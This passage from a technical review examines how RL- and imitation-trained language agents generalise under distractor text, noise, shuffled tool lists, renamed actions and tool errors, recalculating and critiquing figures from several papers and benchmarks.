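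The theorem does not apply directly to mazes, shops or robot hands, because it assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the environment. According to *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026), Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) extended it to sequences of decisions that do affect it. The 2026 paper considers agents that are not told about the shift and have to infer it from their own history, so the knowledge has to be in their memory. *General agents contain world models* (2025) derives a related result for agents that can pursue many different goals, along with algorithms for extracting the world model from the policy. All these results start from an agent that already does well across many conditions, and they don't guarantee that varied training will produce one.

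They also do not show which goal the agent has learned. Richens and Everitt assume that the utility function is known and exclude changes to it. The umbrella calculation gives 80 per cent only because being right is worth the same on wet and dry days. If being right on a dry day were worth 9/7 as much, the same behaviour would imply a 90 per cent chance of rain. Amin and Singh's result suggests that more experiments could separate the two possibilities for an agent that acts optimally, but that would be a separate inference about its goal.

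Once the coin moves, the CoinRun agent that runs to the right-hand end of the level has high regret by the designers' reward, so the theorem implies nothing about what it has learned about the environment. But its regret may be low in every level when measured against its own proxy goal. A version of the theorem for sequences of decisions would then imply that the agent has an accurate model of whatever affects reaching the right-hand end, including the obstacles and the effects of jumping. An agent that pursued the coin would need much the same knowledge.

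## Irrelevant, noisy and reordered observations

A hidden parameter changes what an agent should do without changing what it sees. An advertisement between two search results does the opposite, because the page looks different but the right click is still the right click. To create such a perturbation, a designer replaces the observation function $\phi$ with a randomly chosen $\phi_\theta$ and leaves the dynamics, the reward and the set of actions alone. Song, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *Observational Overfitting in Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

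$$\phi_\theta(s) = h\big(f(s),\, g_\theta(s)\big)$$

where $f(s)$ is the part of the observation that the agent needs, $g_\theta(s)$ is decoration that varies with $\theta$, and $h$ combines the two. An agent that reads only $f(s)$ does equally well under every $\theta$.

Adding distractors, such as advertisements, changes what the agent sees but not what it should do. Reordering a list does the same if the order has no meaning. Corrupting text often changes what the agent should do, even if the facts the text describes stay the same. For example, when a tool returns a truncated list of flights, the best flight is the same, but the agent may have to call the tool again to find it.

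### Irrelevant details that identify a level

Decoration makes memorisation easier when an agent has few training levels. Suppose each of the twenty requests in the toy shop always appears under its own banner. An agent can then identify the level by its banner and learn to click the third link whenever the banner is green. Showing a new random banner on every visit prevents this, but the agent can still identify the level by the wording of the request, which a designer can't randomise without changing the task.

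Song and colleagues call reliance on such details observational overfitting. They found an example in Sonic the Hedgehog, where an agent trained on 47 levels earned reward for moving to the right. Maps of the pixels that most influenced its actions highlighted the timer and scoreboard in the corner of the screen, along with clouds and background textures. An agent that saw only the scoreboard could still reach the same training reward of 5,000. This is probably a version of the script problem from Atari, since in a game without randomness an agent needs only a clock to work out which stored move comes next.

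Covering the scoreboard with a black rectangle during training raised the average reward on 11 new levels from 1,052 to 1,141 with one network and from 1,130 to 1,250 with another. These gains are two to three times the standard deviation between runs, which was 40, but they are only about 10 per cent. The clouds remained visible during this training.

A linear example shows why the number of levels matters. Let the agent observe $W_c s$, which is the same in every level, together with $W_\theta s$, a random scrambling of the same state that differs between levels. Each matrix satisfies $W^\top W = I$, so neither loses information. The agent's action is a linear function of what it sees, and the best action is $Ps$ for some matrix $P$. In a single training level, the policy

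$$a = \alpha\, P W_c^\top (W_c s) + (1-\alpha)\, P W_\theta^\top (W_\theta s) = Ps$$

is perfect for any value of $\alpha$. In a new level $\theta'$ the second term becomes $(1-\alpha) P W_\theta^\top W_{\theta'} s$, which is a jumble unless $\alpha = 1$. The training score gives no reason to prefer $\alpha = 1$, and Song and colleagues prove that in the one-step version of this problem, gradient descent from random starting weights never removes the unwanted term.

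In the standard setting, the state has 100 numbers and the decoration has 1,000. Each extra training level puts 100 more conditions on the 1,000 irrelevant weights behind each action. A policy that fits ten random levels exactly can still use the decoration, but fitting an eleventh rules this out. With more decoration, the agent needs more levels. In the experiments, the generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the amount of decoration.

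Memorisation also depends on the network. To measure memorisation alone, Song and colleagues showed image-processing networks only the decoration, so there was no general rule to learn. The smallest network memorised 30 levels but not 50, a slightly larger one memorised two but not five, and the largest could not memorise two. The order is reversed for generalisation in CoinRun, where the largest of the three does best. A bigger network therefore doesn't always memorise more, although Zhang and colleagues saw no such pattern in their mazes.

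For agents that learn from screen images, the usual way to vary the decoration is image augmentation, which means randomly cropping, shifting or recolouring each frame during training. Random crops and shifts became popular mainly because they let agents learn from fewer frames. Augmentation can also raise scores on held-out levels, but the changes that help differ between games, as one would expect, since what counts as decoration depends on the game. Recolouring, for example, is harmless unless colour matters, as it does when a red key opens a red door. Mirroring the image is worse, because "left" becomes the wrong move.

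### Extra text in four environments

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test on language agents. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in one text environment at a time and tested it in the others. The environments were ALFWorld (household chores), WebShop, Sokoban (a box-pushing puzzle) and SciWorld (a simulated laboratory). They used GRPO with eight attempts per task, usually for 150 updates.

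Training started from two versions of the model, one with no further preparation and one with a warm-up that the model needed in order to learn SciWorld. The warm-up mixed expert demonstrations from SciWorld with the model's own recorded attempts at ALFWorld and WebShop.

In the perturbed runs, the agent's observations included extra text irrelevant to the goal. In ALFWorld, this text described additional objects, such as a rusty fork near the sink. WebShop pages gained advertisements, trivial product details and fake products that could not be selected. In Sokoban, the extra lines described things like a leaking pipe outside the walls. The additions ranged from about 25 sentences per observation in ALFWorld to one advertisement and one product detail on a WebShop product page. They appeared in half of the warmed-up model's attempts. The appendix gives 100 per cent for the other model, but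 the main text gives 50 per cent for the experiments as a whole.

These are the success rates, in per cent, without the warm-up. Italics mark the environment in which the model trained.

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 34.4 | 12.5 |
| ALFWorld | *73.0* | 15.2 | 14.0 |
| ALFWorld, extra text | *73.5* | 23.8 | 11.2 |
| WebShop | 10.8 | *58.0* | 12.8 |
| WebShop, extra text | 17.8 | *62.0* | 11.0 |
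| Sokoban | 20.5 | 15.0 | *48.5* |
| Sokoban, extra text | 21.2 | 24.8 | *49.2* |

And these are the rates with the warm-up:

| Training | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban | SciWorld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up only | 21.9 | 38.3 | 14.1 | 18.0 |
| ALFWorld | *82.5* | 30.5 | 9.8 | 10.0 |
| ALFWorld, extra text | *78.5* | 30.3 | 11.0 | 12.5 |
| WebShop | 17.0 | *67.0* | 9.0 | 13.8 |
| WebShop, extra text | 25.8 | *66.0* | 11.8 | 15.5 |
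| Sokoban | 20.0 | 34.0 | *49.8* | 13.0 |
| Sokoban, extra text | 20.8 | 37.0 | *51.5* | 13.0 |
| SciWorld | 19.8 | 35.8 | 12.0 | *38.2* |

Ordinary training raised scores in the training environment and usually lowered them elsewhere. These losses are not inevitable, since Xi and colleagues found small average gains when they tested transfer between environments. However, the two teams used different models and mostly different environments.

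The extra text clearly helped in several cases. After Sokoban training without the warm-up, the WebShop score was 24.8 with the extra text and 15.0 without it. The untrained model scored 34.4, however, so the additions made the drop smaller but did not teach the model anything new about shopping. With the extra text, only one of the fifteen scores outside the training environment was above its starting point, which was the ALFWorld score after WebShop training (25.8, up from 21.9). Without the warm-up, the additions also lowered both Sokoban scores. In the training environment, the largest fall was four points.

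### Two ways to calculate the gain

Liu and colleagues summarise each run as the percentage change, relative to ordinary training, in the summed scores outside the training environment. For the model without the warm-up they report gains of 32.6, 35.5 and 42.5 per cent, but their own success rates give about 20, 22 and 30 per cent under that definition. The reported figures almost exactly match a different quantity, the share of the drop in scores from training that the extra text prevented. For the warmed-up model, the reported figures follow the definition.

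Both measures are reasonable, but a reader who compares the two sets as printed will think that the warm-up made the method much less effective than it did. The table gives both measures for every run, calculated from the success rates:

| Trained on | No warm-up, gain | No warm-up, share of loss prevented | Warm-up, gain | Warm-up, share of loss prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 20% | 33% | 7% | 17% |
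| WebShop | 22% | 35% | 33% | 94% |
| Sokoban | 30% | 43% | 6% | 34% |

Extra text therefore prevented between a sixth and nearly all of the loss, and about a third in most runs. The tables give one figure per condition and no range across repeated runs, so some of this variation may be due to chance.

### Why extra text might help

Liu and colleagues got the idea for the intervention by comparing the four environments. They ranked each environment by how well agents trained in it did in the others, then added up the ranks, so a lower total is better. They compared these totals with the amount of information in a state, measured as its average length in characters, and with planning complexity, measured as the average number of steps the warmed-up model took, counting each failure as 50 steps.

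| Trained on | Characters per state | Steps per attempt | Sum of ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciWorld | 2,851 | 43.5 | 3 |
| Sokoban | 3,114 | 44.0 | 5 |
| WebShop | 3,063 | 33.9 | 6 |
| ALFWorld | 1,572 | 42.0 | 8 |

They think the two best environments score high on both properties, while WebShop needs little planning and ALFWorld shows little text. Realism doesn't explain the ranking, since Sokoban is an abstract puzzle and ALFWorld imitates a real kitchen.

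Four environments are too few to establish this. Neither property alone ranks them correctly, and with two properties and four cases, some explanation will nearly always fit. On the planning measure, "high" and "medium" are also only a step and a half apart. The measure counts failures as long plans, so it partly reflects how hard the environment is for this model.

The same data could also mean that agents forget more as they specialise, since ALFWorld training raised the model's score in its own environment most, by 60.6 points, and produced the worst results elsewhere. Liu and colleagues tested this by training longer in Sokoban, until the gain there reached 68.4 points. The agent still ranked above those trained in ALFWorld and WebShop, which suggests that specialisation is not the full explanation. But its average score in the other three environments fell from 22.3 to 21.4, and longer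 training in SciWorld lowered the corresponding average from 22.5 to 20.8, so specialisation does seem to reduce performance elsewhere.

The intervention is better evidence because it changes the text without changing the task. But it doesn't isolate the amount of information as the cause, since the additions made observations longer, more varied and more cluttered all at once. Adding the same paragraph to every observation would make them just as long without the variety, so comparing the two conditions could separate the effects of length and variety. If the benefit comes from learning to search for what matters, as Liu and colleagues suggest, the fixed paragraph should help much less.

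Some of the additions are also easy to spot, since the advertisements carry a label and the Sokoban lines state that the object is unreachable. An agent could learn to skip anything labelled this way, which would be a new shortcut and wouldn't help it with clutter that looks relevant. ALFWorld has the opposite problem, because the invented objects can include knives and a sample task asks the agent to put two knives in a drawer. The right actions stay the same, because the agent can't pick up an invented knife, but a line that mentions one is misleading.

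### Reasoning and warm-up

Liu and colleagues also varied how the model trained, and these choices made as much difference as the extra text. Their agents normally write out their reasoning before each action. Without this reasoning in both training and testing, the warmed-up model trained in Sokoban scored 74.8 per cent there, up from 49.8 per cent, but its average in the other three environments fell from 22.3 to 14.3. After ALFWorld training without the warm-up, turning off reasoning raised the ALFWorld score from 73.0 to 77.0 but cut the WebShop score from 15.2 to 0.8.

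A higher score in training with a lower one everywhere else is what one would expect from a shortcut. An agent that goes straight from observation to action can learn that certain phrases on the page call for certain commands, and those phrases don't occur in other environments. The comparison has a weakness, though. Reasoning was off during the tests too, and the tables don't include an untrained model without reasoning. Some of the fall may come from having to act without thinking in an unfamiliar place, whatever the model learned in training. There were exceptions as well: agents trained in WebShop did better on Sokoban without reasoning, with and without the warm-up. (The paper reports some of these changes as falls of more than 200 per cent. A success rate can't fall that far, and most of the figures again make sense only as multiples of the loss from training.)

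The warm-up helped preserve the model's skill in the environments it covered. Sokoban training lowered the WebShop score from 34.4 to 15.0 without the warm-up, but only from 38.3 to 34.0 with it. The recordings from WebShop and ALFWorld were the model's own attempts, including the failed ones, so some exposure to an environment may be enough to preserve skill there. The warm-up did not include Sokoban, where the score after WebShop training rose from 12.5 to 12.8 without the warm-up but fell from 14.1 to 9.0 with it. The paper gives two different values for the WebShop scores after ALFWorld training, but the warm-up reduces the loss under either.

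### Corrupted text

Besides the vague requests and tool errors, *Learning to Act under Noise* uses a separate language model to make the simulated user contradictory or long-winded, and to cut tool outputs short, pad them or put wrong information in them. The padding is a distractor in the strict sense. The other changes can alter the best next action, since the agent may need to ask a question or check a result, so the agent learns to recover from noise as well as to ignore it.

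The most useful result is an ablation, a comparison that removes one part of the method at a time. It used Qwen3-8B on simulated food-delivery tasks. The figures are average success rates in per cent:

| Training | Test with noise | Test without noise |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.75 | 13.75 |
| No noise | 16.00 | 21.25 |
| Noise in every attempt | 13.25 | 14.75 |
| Noise in some attempts, constant difficulty | 20.00 | 21.50 |
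| Noise in some attempts, rising difficulty | 21.50 | 22.25 |

Adding noise to every attempt removed most of the benefit of training, even in the noisy test. Results were best when at most half of the attempts were noisy. The schedule raises the difficulty when the success rate in noisy attempts comes within five points of the rate in clean ones. This comparison is impossible in a run without clean attempts, so the poor result in the third row may be due to a badly controlled schedule as well as too much noise.

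GRPO-style updates favour clean attempts over noisy ones when both are scored together, because the clean ones are easier. Suppose three of four clean attempts at a task succeed and one of four noisy ones does. Scoring all eight together gives each success an advantage of +1 and each failure −1, so the clean attempts average +0.5. The method therefore scores the two groups separately. A success under noise then gets an advantage of +1.73 and a clean success +0.58, and both groups average zero.

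Across six kinds of task, the 8B model trained this way scored 1.25 to 5.5 points higher in noisy tests than a model trained with the same algorithm without noise, and 0.5 to 2.5 points higher in clean ones. The noisy tests come from AgentNoiseBench, by Wang and colleagues, which shares several authors with the paper on the training method and sorts noise into the same two types, user and tool. The tests are therefore better evidence that the agent copes with the sort of noise it trained on than that it copes with unfamiliar kinds. On retail tasks with noise, the agent also made fewer tool calls than the untrained model, 11.4 per episode against 13.9, but its replies were about twice as long. Meituan's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes using the idea at a much larger scale, adding noise to the training environments of a model with 560 billion parameters.

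### The same information in another order

An agent can also overfit to the layout of its input. In *Reinforcement Learning for Aligning Large Language Models Agents with Interactive Environments*, Aissi, Romac and colleagues (2024) trained small language models on household tasks and grid worlds, with every observation in one format. After training, two of the models succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time on the household tasks, up from at most 45 per cent. Performance dropped when the same information was given in other formats, including one that changed only the order of the goal, the observation and the possible actions. They call this prompt overfitting. To reduce it, they add a term to the training loss that makes the model's internal representations of the same situation more similar across formats, and those of different situations less similar.

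An agent can learn a more specific shortcut from the order of a list. If the refund tool is always third in a tool menu, the agent can learn to choose the third tool whenever a customer complains, without reading the descriptions. Shuffling the menu makes this rule fail.

Tests on existing models suggest that position often matters. In *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?* (2024), shuffling the tool list lowered an open DeepSeek model's success rate from 41 to 27 per cent on one set of tasks, while GPT-3.5's changed by only about 3 points. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) offered models two tools with identical listings. For two small models, the first tool's share of the choices was 72 points higher than the second's. This preference does no harm when the tools are identical, because the agent has to pick one of them somehow. The preference can also reverse. When a listing praised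 a tool whose limit was too small for the job, one of the models favoured whichever tool was listed second about as strongly.

There is much less evidence on shuffling during training, and experiments that shuffle tool lists or action menus while an agent trains are hard to find. *SATA-BENCH* (2025) measured position bias by permuting the answers to multiple-choice questions, but left training on shuffled answers to future work.

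In the closest controlled comparison, *Maya a1*, Khan and L (2026) fine-tuned two copies of Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that picks one option from a list in a single step, on 2,818 examples. One copy saw the options in a fixed order and the other in random order. They then asked each copy 951 questions with the options in several orders and counted how often the answer changed.

| Model | Answer changes, all questions | Answer changes, English only | Average accuracy |
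|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 25.8% | 19.7% | 69.1% |
| Fine-tuned, fixed order | 11.4% | 8.3% | 86.6% |
| Fine-tuned, shuffled | 7.2% | 4.5% | 86.3% |
| Fine-tuned, layout that hides the order | 0.5% | 0.3% | 86.0% |

Most of the improvement came from fine-tuning, and shuffling accounts for 4.2 of the 18.6 points. On English questions, which the model understands better, shuffling nearly halved the remaining changes. It did not make the model more accurate. The last row comes from changing the model's input so that all options share the same positions and can't influence one another. Where a designer can do that, it works much better than training the model to ignore the order, but it is harder to apply to an ordinary language agent, which reads its menu as running text. The size of the effect may not carry over to agents, because Laya makes a single decision and language models wrote and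 labelled the questions.

Shuffling can raise scores without making a model less sensitive to order. In *Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (2025), fine-tuning Llama-3-8B on logic problems with shuffled premises raised its average score from 62.9 to 70.7 per cent on problems in the original order and from 61.8 to 69.0 per cent on shuffled ones. The gap between the two orders grew slightly, from 1.1 to 1.7 points. The shuffled copies may have helped only by adding more training data.

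With GRPO, it should matter whether all the attempts in a group see the tools in the same order. If an agent always names the first of five tools and all eight attempts see the same order, every attempt names the same tool and earns the same reward, so the agent learns nothing. If each attempt gets its own random order, at least one names the right tool in 83 per cent of groups, and the update makes the agent more likely to name that tool for that request. Separate orders thus provide some of the exploration the agent would otherwise lack. For random tool faults, Sakib's results favoured giving every attempt in a group the same faults, but a fault hides the difference between good and bad choices, which a shuffled menu can reveal.

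Shuffling is a mistake when the order carries information, as it does in the steps of a recipe, the lines of an error log and, less obviously, search results. In *Decision Models as Rerankers* (2026), models choose among documents that an earlier search stage has ranked, so a document's position is a legitimate hint about its relevance. The researchers reran three of their test sets with the documents in random order to see how much the models relied on position.

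The toy shop has the same feature. Suppose a page lists ten products, and a suitable one comes first half of the time and is otherwise equally likely to be in any of the other nine places. An agent that reads from the top opens 3.5 listings on average to find the product, compared with 5.5 on a shuffled page. Looking at the top product first is therefore sensible, and the first-result agent's mistake is to buy it unread. Training only on shuffled pages discourages that mistake but also removes any reason to start at the top. Shuffling only some of the pages would still penalise buying unread while preserving that reason.

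## Renamed tools, changed rules and changed scaffolds

An interface perturbation changes how the agent names and calls its actions, whereas shuffling a tool menu only reorders the names. The tasks and the effects of the actions stay the same. If the toy shop's "click" command becomes "press", pressing a link does exactly what clicking it did.

Renaming an action can defeat an agent that would pass all the earlier tests. Suppose an agent has learned to read each listing, compare it with the request and find the right jacket, but has only ever bought things by writing "click[Buy]" and has memorised that command. If it goes on writing "click" in a shop that accepts only "press", it buys nothing.

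### Renaming the actions of trained agents

Gu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Agents Learn from Trajectory-SFT*, built a test called PIPE, the Perturb Interface Protocol for Evaluation. A small program between the agent and the environment replaces the action names in everything the agent reads, then translates the agent's commands back before the environment receives them. The prompt still describes what each action does, so the agent has the information it needs to work out the new names. If it uses an old name, it gets an error.

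Each environment has two renamed versions. One uses synonyms, such as "find" for "search", and the other uses meaningless symbols such as "z1". If the original score is $s_0$ and the renamed versions give $s_1$ and $s_2$, the average change is

$$\Delta = \frac{s_1 + s_2}{2} - s_0$$

Gu and colleagues applied PIPE to 16 environments from two collections, AgentBench and AgentGym. They began with agents that other groups had already trained by trajectory-SFT, that is, by imitating recorded action sequences. AgentLM, for example, is a set of Llama 2 models that learned from recordings made in AgentBench's own environments. These are the scores on AgentBench's version of WebShop:

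| Model | Original names | Synonyms | Symbols |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentLM-7b | 55.2 | 1.3 | 2.4 |
| AgentLM-14b | 61.2 | 4.4 | 3.1 |
| AgentLM-70b | 50.2 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Agent-FLAN | 46.1 | 13.6 | 0.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.0 | 56.4 | 50.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48.3 | 44.3 | 38.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 36.2 | 34.2 | 1.3 |

AgentLM-14b, the best agent under the original names, lost more than 90% of its score when two words changed. The largest AgentLM did no better. But this comparison is between fine-tuned Llama 2 models and unrelated OpenAI models, so it can't isolate the effect of the training.

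A second experiment can. Gu and colleagues fine-tuned four newer models on AgentGym's recordings and tested each one before and after. The "renamed" columns below average the two renamed versions:

| Environment and model | Untrained, original | Untrained, renamed | Trained, original | Trained, renamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop, Qwen3-8B | 10.8 | 13.9 | 86.4 | 82.6 |
| WebShop, Gemma3-12B | 16.0 | 13.2 | 86.5 | 77.4 |
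| SciWorld, Qwen3-8B | 60.1 | 53.0 | 86.2 | 63.3 |
| SciWorld, Gemma3-12B | 38.7 | 32.7 | 84.7 | 53.8 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3-8B | 46.0 | 49.5 | 51.0 | 37.0 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma3-12B | 22.5 | 26.0 | 46.0 | 22.3 |

In WebShop, between 85 and 93 per cent of the gain from training survived the renaming, across all four models. In SciWorld, 30 to 46 per cent survived. In ALFWorld, with the actions renamed, three of the four models did worse after training than before it.

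In some recorded failures, agents kept using the old names. One agent in the renamed WebShop wrote "click", received an error message giving "press" as the correct command, and wrote "click" again. In SciWorld, the trained agents used old names between 3.7 and 14.3 times per task, compared with at most 0.15 times for the same models before training. In ALFWorld, however, Qwen3-8B averaged less than one old name per task, so persistent use of old names may not fully explain its drop in performance there.

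### Other reasons for a lower score

A lower score after renaming doesn't by itself show that a model is still using the old names. GPT-5-mini's score fell from 36.2 to 1.3 when AgentBench's WebShop used symbols, and from 21.9 to about 7 under each of the two renamings in AgentGym's WebShop. But it never used an old name in AgentGym's WebShop, so something else about the renamed shop caused that drop.

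The renaming program may be partly responsible, because it replaces words wherever they occur. In the crafting game TextCraft, "inventory" is both a command and an ordinary noun, so the symbol version tells the agent that it can "z1" an object from "the z2". That is harder for any model to read, however it was trained. Because most untrained models coped, Gu and colleagues conclude that PIPE does not make tasks harder in general, but the average can hide particular models and environments where it does.

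A model's habit of using the original action names can also predate agent training. In SQLGym, an environment for database queries, the "action name" is the standard marker that opens a block of SQL code, which is very common in pretraining data. Before any training on AgentGym's recordings, Gemma3-4B used the old marker 6.9 times per task under the synonym renaming, and its score fell from 9 to 1.

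To measure the preference for old names directly, Gu and colleagues offered agents both names for every action at once. If an agent uses the old names $n_{\text{old}}^{(k)}$ times and the new ones $n_{\text{new}}^{(k)}$ times in task $k$, its Interface Reliance over $K$ tasks is

$$\mathrm{IR} = \exp\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log \frac{n_{\text{old}}^{(k)} + \alpha}{n_{\text{new}}^{(k)} + \alpha}\right)$$

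where $\alpha$, normally 1, prevents division by zero. A value of 1 means no preference. The logarithm stops one long task from dominating. An agent that makes 20 old calls and no new ones in one task, and a single new call in another, has ratios of 21 and 0.5. Their ordinary average is 10.75, but IR gives 3.2. Each agent takes the test twice, with the old names listed first and then second, so that a habit of picking the first name cancels out.

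In SciWorld, IR was between 2.7 and 7.7 for the trained models and below 1 for the same models before training. The highest value was 15.5, for AgentLM-14b in AgentBench's ALFWorld, where only the labels "THOUGHT" and "ACTION" that the agent writes before each step were renamed. With $\alpha$ at 0.5 and 2, this value becomes 29.8 and 8.3, almost exactly what 14.5 uses of the old labels and none of the new would give. The agent therefore used only the old labels, and its high IR mostly reflects the length of its episodes.

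The metric also does not detect the most dramatic failure. In AgentBench's WebShop, AgentLM-14b and AgentLM-70b have IRs of 1.00 and 0.93, although both scored close to zero when only the new names worked. They may take whichever name comes first, or make so few valid calls of either kind that $\alpha$ dominates the ratio. Or the rest of their behaviour may be normal as long as the familiar words appear somewhere in the prompt. An agent with no preference between two names may still be unable to manage with only the new one.

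### What goes with less reliance

Gu and colleagues think agents learn what tools mean when they have few tools and many examples of each. WebShop in AgentGym has two actions and 3,930 recorded trajectories, and its agents kept most of their gains. SciWorld, by comparison, has 26 actions and 2,120 trajectories. Gu and colleagues therefore recommend providing more examples per tool or introducing tools gradually.

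This pattern comes from comparing environments, and nobody varied the number of tools to test it. AgentBench's WebShop also has two actions but only 351 trajectories, so it fits the pattern only if the number of trajectories is what matters. The Weather environment does not fit at all. It has 19 tools and 311 trajectories, the fewest per tool of any environment, but its trained agents hardly ever used an old name. Weather's synonyms mostly swap "get" for "fetch" inside long tool names that the agent probably has to copy from the prompt, so the kind of name may matter as well as the number of names.

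Agent-FLAN was trained on data designed to separate reasoning from format, and its scores often changed little after the renaming. But its ALFWorld score was already zero under the original names, so it could not fall, and its WebShop score collapsed like those of the other agents.

The length of training has no consistent effect. When Gu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for eight passes over AgentLM's training data, its score in a database environment at first rose under the original names and fell under the new ones. With more training, the score under the new names recovered. The recovery was weaker in an environment for operating-system commands, and in SciWorld (where they used AgentGym's recordings) the gap between the two scores persisted throughout training. Someone who uses the score under the original names to decide when to stop training could easily pick the version that performs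 worst under new names.

### Random names during training

Trajectory-SFT does not discourage this kind of memorisation. If the command for following a link is "click" in every recording, a model can predict it perfectly by remembering the word or by looking it up in the prompt, and the training loss is the same either way. Suppose instead that the command has one of ten names, drawn afresh for each recording and listed in the prompt. A model that ignores the list can do no better than give each name a probability of one tenth, which adds $\ln 10 \approx 2.3$ to the training loss at every call. If the model looks the name up, the added loss is almost zero.

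*Hammer* (2024) applied this idea to models that call functions. Its method, function masking, replaces the names of functions and parameters in the training examples with random strings, so the model has to use the descriptions to choose a function. ToolEVO used plausible new names instead of random ones, and its agents coped with unfamiliar tool changes even though they too learned by imitation. Models can evidently learn to read the interface by imitation, as long as the interface varies during training.

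Masking, like shuffling search results, has the drawback of removing a legitimate clue. A function called "get_capital" probably returns a capital, and a model trained only on random strings gets no practice using that clue when the description is vague. Masking also leaves the call format unchanged, so an agent may learn to look up any name and still fail when a new scaffold requires a different format.

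### AgentRobustBench

AgentRobustBench tests a wider range of changes, and Zhou and colleagues pair it with a training method that uses domain randomisation, a technique from robotics. The benchmark starts with 199 tasks from five existing collections. Each task requires a single tool call. The benchmark applies 22 perturbations to these tasks wherever they fit, which produces 3,522 more tests.

The perturbations fall into four groups. In the first, four perturbations reword or misspell the request or the tool descriptions. Six add extra tools, usually with the same name as the correct one. Another six add a rival tool and change names and advertised costs or speeds so that the names mislead. The last six return an error after the agent's first call, such as a timeout or a rate-limit message, and the agent is scored on what it does next. Zhou and colleagues tie most types to a bug report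 from real agent software. In one report, two servers registered tools under the same name and the software froze.

Across 21 models, rewording lowered accuracy by less than 5 points, and extra tools mostly lowered it by 10 to 20. Tool errors reduced it by about 30 points on average, and misleading listings by about 40. Larger models were not reliably better. With tool errors, the accuracy of the tool-calling model LoopTool fell by 30 points at 8 billion parameters and by 40 at 32 billion.

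The benchmark itself may cause part of the loss from misleading listings. Two of the six types give the correct tool an abbreviated name. In one printed example, the user asks for the capital of Brazil. The tool "country_info.capital" is still on the list, but the benchmark now accepts only a new tool called "cou_info.cap". The user doesn't mention cost or speed, so the original tool looks like a sensible choice, but choosing it scores zero. No model got more than 22 per cent on either abbreviated type, and the two types together make up about 41 per cent of the tests in this group.

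### Training on perturbed tool calls

The training method, ToolRL-DR, changes only the data in an existing recipe called ToolRL, which trains Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with GRPO on about 4,000 tool-calling examples. In one version, ToolRL-DR-Full, every example carries one of the 16 perturbations that can be written into a prompt in advance. In the other, ToolRL-DR-Mixed, about half do. Neither includes tool errors, because those happen only after a call. These are the accuracies in per cent:

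| Training | No change | Reworded text | Extra tools | Misleading listings | Tool errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8 | 59.4 | 41.3 | 16.2 | 37.1 |
| Imitation, unchanged data | 59.8 | 57.9 | 41.4 | 15.5 | 2.1 |
| ToolRL, unchanged data | 63.8 | 61.8 | 49.5 | 18.8 | 32.3 |
| ToolRL-DR-Mixed | 65.8 | 60.9 | 50.6 | 29.5 | 42.6 |
| ToolRL-DR-Full | 64.3 | 63.4 | 49.6 | 31.2 | 41.2 |

Perturbed training had its clearest direct effect on misleading listings, where accuracy rose from about 27 to 44 per cent, excluding the two doubtful abbreviated types. It did not improve accuracy with extra tools, even though six of the sixteen training perturbations were of that kind. Zhou and colleagues suspect that the model is too small to tell apart tools with the same name. Performance on unchanged tasks did not visibly drop.

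Some of the benefit carried over between groups. A model trained only on rewording and extra tools reached 23.0 per cent on misleading listings, compared with 18.8 for ToolRL. With a training set of the same size that also included misleading listings, the score rose to 30.3. So roughly a third of the improvement came without training on misleading listings.

The baseline may not be entirely free of interface variation, incidentally. ToolRL's training examples come partly from Hammer's data, which could include masked names.

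### Why tool errors did less damage

The last column shows that tool errors lowered scores by 31.5 points for ToolRL and 23.1 for ToolRL-DR-Full, relative to unchanged tasks. The loss was about 27 per cent smaller for ToolRL-DR-Full, which is surprising because tool errors never occurred in training.

Zhou and colleagues explain this by arguing that training on awkward inputs teaches the model to keep trying, and that the habit carries over to errors. As evidence, they sort the failures according to whether the model made a second call. The ToolRL model failed 808 of 1,194 tests with tool errors, and in 380 of these failures it made no second call, often telling the user to try again later. ToolRL-DR-Full failed 702 and made no second call in about 240 of them. It made a wrong second call slightly more often than ToolRL, about 462 times compared with 428.

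The starting model's results complicate this account, because it lost only 23.7 points from tool errors before any of this training. Ordinary ToolRL training widened the gap to 31.5 points, while perturbed training left it almost unchanged at 23.1. By this measure, perturbed training mainly prevented harm that ordinary training caused. That is plausible, since every training example ends after one call, and a model that practises only single, error-free calls may learn to stop after making one. The imitation-trained model fits this explanation and has a much larger gap, scoring 59.8 per cent on unchanged tasks and 2.1 per cent after an error.

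The individual errors give a mixed answer:

| Error after the first call | No training | ToolRL | ToolRL-DR-Full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 54.3 | 47.7 | 54.8 |
| Rate limit | 19.1 | 7.0 | 19.1 |
| Authorisation refused | 19.6 | 10.6 | 21.6 |
| Server error | 39.7 | 33.7 | 47.2 |
| Unreadable response | 54.3 | 56.8 | 59.3 |
| Response in the wrong format | 35.7 | 38.2 | 45.2 |

For the first three, perturbed training brings the model back to roughly where it started. For the last three, the model ends 5 to 10 points higher than it started, which could reflect a real gain in persistence or just better tool-calling skill. Each figure has a margin of error of up to 7 points, and each condition had only one training run. Sorting the starting model's failures in the same way would help show whether perturbed training made the model more persistent or only kept it from becoming less so.

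An even more direct test would make the error happen again. Zhou and colleagues ran this test only on the ToolRL model, whose success rate after a timeout fell from 47.7 to 14.6 per cent when the error could recur up to three times. We therefore don't know whether the supposedly persistent model would have kept going.

The scoring also treats persistence as correct, giving full marks for repeating a call to the correct tool and none for asking the user for help. That seems fair after a timeout, but sending the same credentials again after a refused login is usually pointless, so the "failures" in that row include some behaviour that a user would prefer. Each test ends with the second call, so it can't distinguish an agent that recovers from one that would repeat itself indefinitely. Sakib's agents, which trained on tool faults in tasks that need many calls, are better evidence about recovery.

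### When the rules change

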